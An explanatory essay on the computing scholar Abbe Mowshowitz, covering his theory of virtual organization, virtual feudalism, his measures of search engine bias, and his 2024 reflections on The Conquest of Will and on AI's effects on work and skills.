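In 1977 Mowshowitz published *Inside Information: Computers in Fiction*, an anthology with his own commentary that extends the last chapter of *The Conquest of Will*. He hoped that stories would get more people talking about the social consequences of computers. Author Wars' *Control of Behavior* lists one of his essays in the anthology as "Control of Behavior". A section of the earlier chapter has the same title, so he seems to have reused at least part of the chapter's plan.

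Mowshowitz next examined other researchers' work on the social effects of computing. In *On Approaches to the Study of Social Issues in Computing* (1981), he sorted it into five positions, which he called technicism, progressive individualism, elitism, pluralism and radical criticism. These correspond to broader traditions in social thought. Pluralists in political theory, for instance, see power as divided among competing groups. His own 1977 lecture would fit most easily under radical criticism.

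Mowshowitz argued that research on social issues is closely tied to policy, and that presuming scholars are objective about these issues is misleading and dangerous. This follows from his view that in management science a technical method can hide a choice of goals. His argument also applies to his own work, and the colleague's joke about theology suggests that readers could see where he stood. The article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly of the main American society for computer scientists, in a department edited by Rob Kling, another early researcher on the social effects of computing.

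By then Mowshowitz was also doing a lot of committee work:

- **Ethics:** In 1977 he took part in a workshop on ethics in computing that Donn Parker organized at SRI International, the renamed Stanford Research Institute. He developed a classification of ethical issues there, which informed the discussions that led to the ACM's 1992 code of ethics.
- **International work:** From 1977 to 1997 he belonged to Working Group 9.2, on computers and social accountability, of the International Federation for Information Processing. He also edited the proceedings of the federation's second conference on Human Choice and Computers, held in Austria in June 1979.
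- **Dutch policy:** In 1979 he and Kling were consultants to the Rathenau Commission, which studied the effects of microelectronics on society for the Dutch science policy ministry.
- **The ACM:** He was vice-chairman of its special interest group on computers and society from 1983 to 1985, and chairman from 1985 to 1987.

He also wrote background reports for the US Office of Technology Assessment, including *Information, Globalization, and National Sovereignty* (1987). In the 1977 lecture he had complained that citizens were leaving policy to technical experts. He was now advising the government as an expert himself, but the office left the decisions to elected politicians, which reduced the conflict with his earlier complaint.

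## What did he argue after The Conquest of Will?

In the late 1970s Mowshowitz saw a resemblance between global companies and virtual memory, a technique that lets a computer run programs too big for its main memory. A program refers to each piece of data by a virtual address. The operating system keeps a table matching these addresses to physical locations and updates the table when it moves data between memory and disk, so the program can keep using the same address.

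A clothing company can treat its factories in much the same way. Suppose it needs 10,000 shirts a month, sewn to a certain pattern. If its managers define that need without naming a factory, they can move the sewing from Portugal to Vietnam without changing design or sales.

The Delft discussions with Henk van Dongen and others helped Mowshowitz turn the analogy into a theory of virtual organization. He published a formal definition in 1994 and a book in 2002. In *On the Theory of Virtual Organization* (1997), he called the things that can meet a task's requirements its "satisfiers". Managers can switch satisfiers while the requirements stay the same, and he thought that doing so properly and systematically could greatly improve performance.

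The term "virtual organization" is a little misleading now, because many people would take it to mean one whose staff work from home. Mowshowitz called a company virtual if it managed by switching, for example by reconsidering its suppliers, regardless of where its staff worked.

### When a switch pays

Suppose a firm pays supplier A 100 a month for a service. Supplier B would charge 90 a month, but switching would cost a one-time 15. After one month with B, the firm would have spent 105, which is 5 more than if it had stayed with A. After two months, it would have spent 195 instead of 200. In general, switching saves money if the total monthly savings while the firm stays with the new supplier are more than the cost of switching.

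If supplier C then offers the same service for 85, with the same switching cost, the firm would save only 5 a month by moving again. It wouldn't come out ahead until its fourth month with C. A firm that switched every time it found a lower price could easily lose money.

Mowshowitz acknowledged that switching has costs, but some are hard to measure. A supplier who has worked with a firm for years knows its habits and may have bought equipment that is useful only for serving that firm. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that such specialized investments give firms a reason to sign long contracts or do the work themselves. A supplier who might lose the business next month has little reason to make these investments. This limits how far virtual organization can sensibly go, even if computers make it very easy to find another supplier.

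Mowshowitz returned to the calculation in 2005, in a paper with Akira Kawaguchi on quantifying the switching model. The City College of New York profile also lists a 2011 paper, with three other researchers, on using "switch options" to select sensor services. The profile describes his later interest as the connection between switching and dynamic resource allocation, or reassigning resources as conditions change.

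### Workers and knowledge

Mowshowitz thought that virtual organization caused serious social harm, because managers can treat labor as one more requirement. In his 2024 introduction, he wrote that managers can move people in and out of the workplace as they do materials, or replace them with machines. Companies can also turn full-time jobs into part-time ones to avoid paying for health insurance and pensions. Small and medium-sized suppliers suffer too, since they can no longer count on long relationships with their customers.

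Mowshowitz's later work extends his complaint from the 1970s that organizations were breaking judgment into routine steps. A worker is easiest to replace when the employer can describe the job without describing the person who does it. Once a company has put a skilled employee's knowledge into software, it depends less on that employee. He expected a market for such knowledge to develop, much as a labor market had developed in the Industrial Revolution.

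He later predicted that replacing human labor with machines would damage the nuclear family, just as the move from crafts to factories had damaged the extended family. This is one of his weaker arguments. Peter Laslett and other historians found that most English households were already nuclear long before the factories, so industrialization probably changed families less than he suggested. The more modest claim that unstable work can be hard on families still holds.

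Mowshowitz used the term "information commodity" for information packaged so that it can be priced and sold, such as a database or a tax program that does part of an accountant's job. In 1992 he published three papers on the market value of these goods, covering their nature, supply price and demand price. They are difficult to price because the first copy of a program may cost millions to produce and the next almost nothing, and because the same program can be worth far more to one buyer than to another. Mowshowitz developed mathematical models of the price for both sellers and buyers. He saw information commodities as a key part of the economics of virtual organization.

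### Virtual feudalism

In 1997 Mowshowitz contributed a chapter called "Virtual Feudalism" to *Beyond Calculation*, a collection about the next fifty years of computing. He and William Benzon updated the argument in a working paper, *Virtual Feudalism in the Twenty-First Century* (2019). They argued that separating requirements from the means of satisfying them weakens personal, political and business loyalties. A company with no loyalty to a place distances itself from the countries where it operates, and governments can't control such companies indefinitely. Power and authority then pass into private hands, as under feudalism, except that the new lords depend on resources spread around the world instead of land. They explored this through three fictional scenarios, each about a different person.

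In 2024 Mowshowitz still expected virtual organizations to gradually take over functions of government. He wrote that national governments kept their armed forces but that private actors largely controlled the wealth of nations. He considered the supply problems of the Covid-19 pandemic a temporary setback for global business. He compared the coming arrangement to the British East India Company, which at least nominally served the Crown, and suggested that this time governments might serve the companies.

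The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India, yet the British government took over its territories in 1858. A government that still controls the armed forces could do something similar to a modern company. The word "feudalism" also fits Mowshowitz's claim about private authority much better than his claim about how people would relate to one another. Medieval lords and vassals swore personal loyalty to one another, and he expected virtual organization to destroy loyalty. His forecast is also hard to test because he gave no date by which governments should have lost their functions.

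### Measuring the bias of search engines

Search engine companies were an early example of private companies with a large influence on public life. Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi started publishing on search engine bias around the time the book on virtual organization came out. In *Measuring search engine bias* (2005), they tested a measure of how far the web addresses an engine returns for a query deviate from a fair distribution. Nobody knows what the fair distribution is, so they approximated it with the combined results of a collection of search engines.

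An invented example shows how a comparison like this can work. Three engines each return three addresses. Engine 1 returns a, b and c, engine 2 returns a, b and d, and engine 3 returns a, e and f. In the combined results, a appears three times, b twice, and the other four once each. The cosine is a standard measure of how similar two lists of counts are. For lists like these, it is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the lists have nothing in common, so one minus the cosine can serve as a measure of deviation:

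- Engine 1: 1 − (3 + 2 + 1)/(√3 × √17) = 0.16
- Engine 3: 1 − (3 + 1 + 1)/(√3 × √17) = 0.30

Engine 3 gets the higher value because two of its three addresses appear nowhere else.

Bias in this sense differs from precision and recall, the usual measures of a search engine's quality. Precision is the share of the results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant pages that the engine finds. If an engine answered a query about an election with ten relevant pages that all favored the same candidate, its precision would be perfect, but few people would call the results balanced.

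Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi found that their measure could distinguish between search engines. The values depended on the subject of the search, but the search terms explained little of the variation. They concluded that researchers should draw up a "bias profile" for each engine. This makes sense, because a single average could hide the fact that an engine is ordinary on most subjects but very unusual on one.

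The main weakness of the measure is that it treats the consensus as fair. If every engine leaves out the same important page, none of them looks biased. If one engine finds two excellent pages that the others missed, it looks more biased than they do. The measure shows how unusual an engine's results are, but someone still has to look at them to decide whether they are unfair.

Chen (2003), in *A Study on Content Bias of Web Search Engines*, had already objected that the method gives only a partial view. Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi measured what they called indexical bias, which is bias in the selection of items, not in their content. Chen pointed out that two engines can have the same indexical bias even when the pages they return differ in content.

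Maillé, Maudet and colleagues (2021), in *Are Search Engines Biased?*, criticized the earlier work for lacking a statistical test for bias and ignoring how visible each result is. In the click data they used, the first result has a click rate of 0.364 and the tenth 0.022, so a page that drops from first place to tenth loses about 94% of its clicks. Maillé and his colleagues scored each page by its average visibility across engines, and each engine by how prominently it displayed the high-scoring pages. They then looked for engines with abnormally low scores using Dixon's Q test, which checks whether one value in a small sample is suspiciously far from the rest.

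They kept the assumption that search engines are right on average, so their method has the same problem with errors that all the engines share. The comparison also works best when the engines are independent, but several aren't. Startpage, for example, gets its results from Google.

In 2002 Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi concluded that the only realistic remedy for search engine bias was to make sure people had several engines to choose from, according to *Searching for Web Bias*, a student paper by Andes, Clancy and Phan. Maillé and colleagues report that by June 2020 Google handled 91.75% of searches worldwide. Alternatives existed, but few people used them, so the remedy had mostly failed.

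Researchers still use the term "indexical bias", though its meaning has shifted toward the order of search results. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) credits the term to Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi and uses it to explain how search results can sway undecided voters. People are more likely to read and trust results near the top, so the order can influence them even if no single page is misleading.

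### The Conquest of Will, fifty years on

Ethics International Press reissued *The Conquest of Will* in 2024, with a new introduction that goes through the original book chapter by chapter. Mowshowitz probably wrote most of the introduction early that year, since he calls the US approval of funds based on cryptocurrency spot prices quite recent, and that approval came in January. He says he is neither for nor against capitalism, and neither a Luddite nor a booster of new technology.

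He thinks the book was right about centralized control, and writes that people argue about it less than they did in the 1970s because it has already happened. His evidence is that the pay of top American chief executives rose 1,209.2% from 1978 to 2022, while a typical worker's rose 15.3%, according to the Economic Policy Institute. These figures are good evidence of growing inequality, but they don't show who makes a company's decisions or what computers had to do with it. His better argument, elsewhere in the introduction, is that a company can appear to let its branches decide for themselves while senior managers control the algorithms that every branch uses.

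He also stands by his skepticism about computers in schools and hospitals. For schools, he cites his own discrete mathematics course, whose content changed little over several decades. Test scores fell substantially, and the share of students handing in homework dropped from about 70% to 35%. He thinks the most likely reason is that students have become used to looking things up online and then forgetting them. That may be part of the reason, but the students themselves could also have changed, and one course at one college is too little evidence to tell.

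Mowshowitz acknowledges that The Conquest of Will concentrated on the power of government and paid too little attention to business, which can now use huge amounts of data to influence what people buy. Debt gives companies another kind of control, and he compares Americans with unpayable student loans to indentured servants. His later work on virtual feudalism and search engine bias had already turned to private power.

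In the book, Mowshowitz also failed to foresee social media, or how thoroughly the Internet would undermine the privacy rules of the 1970s. These Fair Information Practice rules restricted who could see the records in large databases and gave people the right to inspect their own records and request corrections. The rules made sense for a government office with a mainframe, but they offer much less protection when people publish details about themselves, or when someone can identify a person by combining sources that contain no name or Social Security number. According to Mowshowitz, attention has shifted to controlling how organizations use personal data, but nobody has yet done this effectively.

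He is less clear about how much of the 1976 warning about surveillance came true. In one place he writes that omniscient government has not emerged and that inescapable visual surveillance has "not yet come to pass". In the conclusion he writes that privacy has "all but disappeared from modern life". Both could be true if businesses did most of the damage to privacy, which seems to be his view.

He defends the book by arguing that the Internet spread too quickly for anyone in the 1970s to predict its effects. It reached 95% of American homes 32 years after it opened to commerce in 1992, whereas the telephone took 113 years and radio 64. But he counts the telephone from its first line and the Internet from its commercial opening. If he had started with the ARPANET, the research network of the late 1960s that led to the Internet, the figure would be about 55 years, which is still much shorter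 than the telephone's but close to radio's.

### His views on AI in 2024

When Mowshowitz wrote the introduction, ChatGPT was little more than a year old. He called regulating the development and use of AI a "critical challenge" and thought that how people treat intelligent machines would profoundly influence human and social evolution. He considered the rush to put AI into every product overblown, but he expected the new systems to last, unlike earlier commercial AI.

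He expected them to replace workers. Word processing had nearly eliminated the office typist, and he thought the people who write reports, contracts and business letters could be next. He thought large productivity gains were likely in the coming decades, and that it was "far from clear" how the people who lost their jobs would find new ones. Society might absorb some of the loss if people studied longer and started work later. Work could also become a privilege that people compete for. Many would then struggle to survive unless governments or markets distributed income differently.

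Mowshowitz also argued that people lose intellectual abilities they don't practice, just as many craft skills disappeared when factories replaced handicrafts. AI's developers say that it will make people more productive and creative, but he thought this would be true at best for a small elite, and that everyone else would struggle to compete with what the elite had made.

Some of his concerns about AI go back to the 1970s, when researchers found that the choice of assumptions was the weakest part of models of social systems. He thought the problem was harder with machine learning, because the results depend on the training data and it may be difficult to explain how a system reached its answer. Courts were already using algorithms in bail and sentencing hearings, despite Joseph Weizenbaum's warning against leaving critical judgments to computers.

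Mowshowitz doubted that AI threatens humanity's existence, without ruling it out. He called the idea "the stuff of science fiction" and said that such an extreme fear was "possibly" unfounded, but that the challenge to people's sense of identity was real. He gave no further argument, and science fiction is an odd reason for doubt from someone who had published an anthology of computer stories to get people thinking about the technology's consequences. In the same section he pointed out that claims about what AI will never be able to do have repeatedly been wrong.
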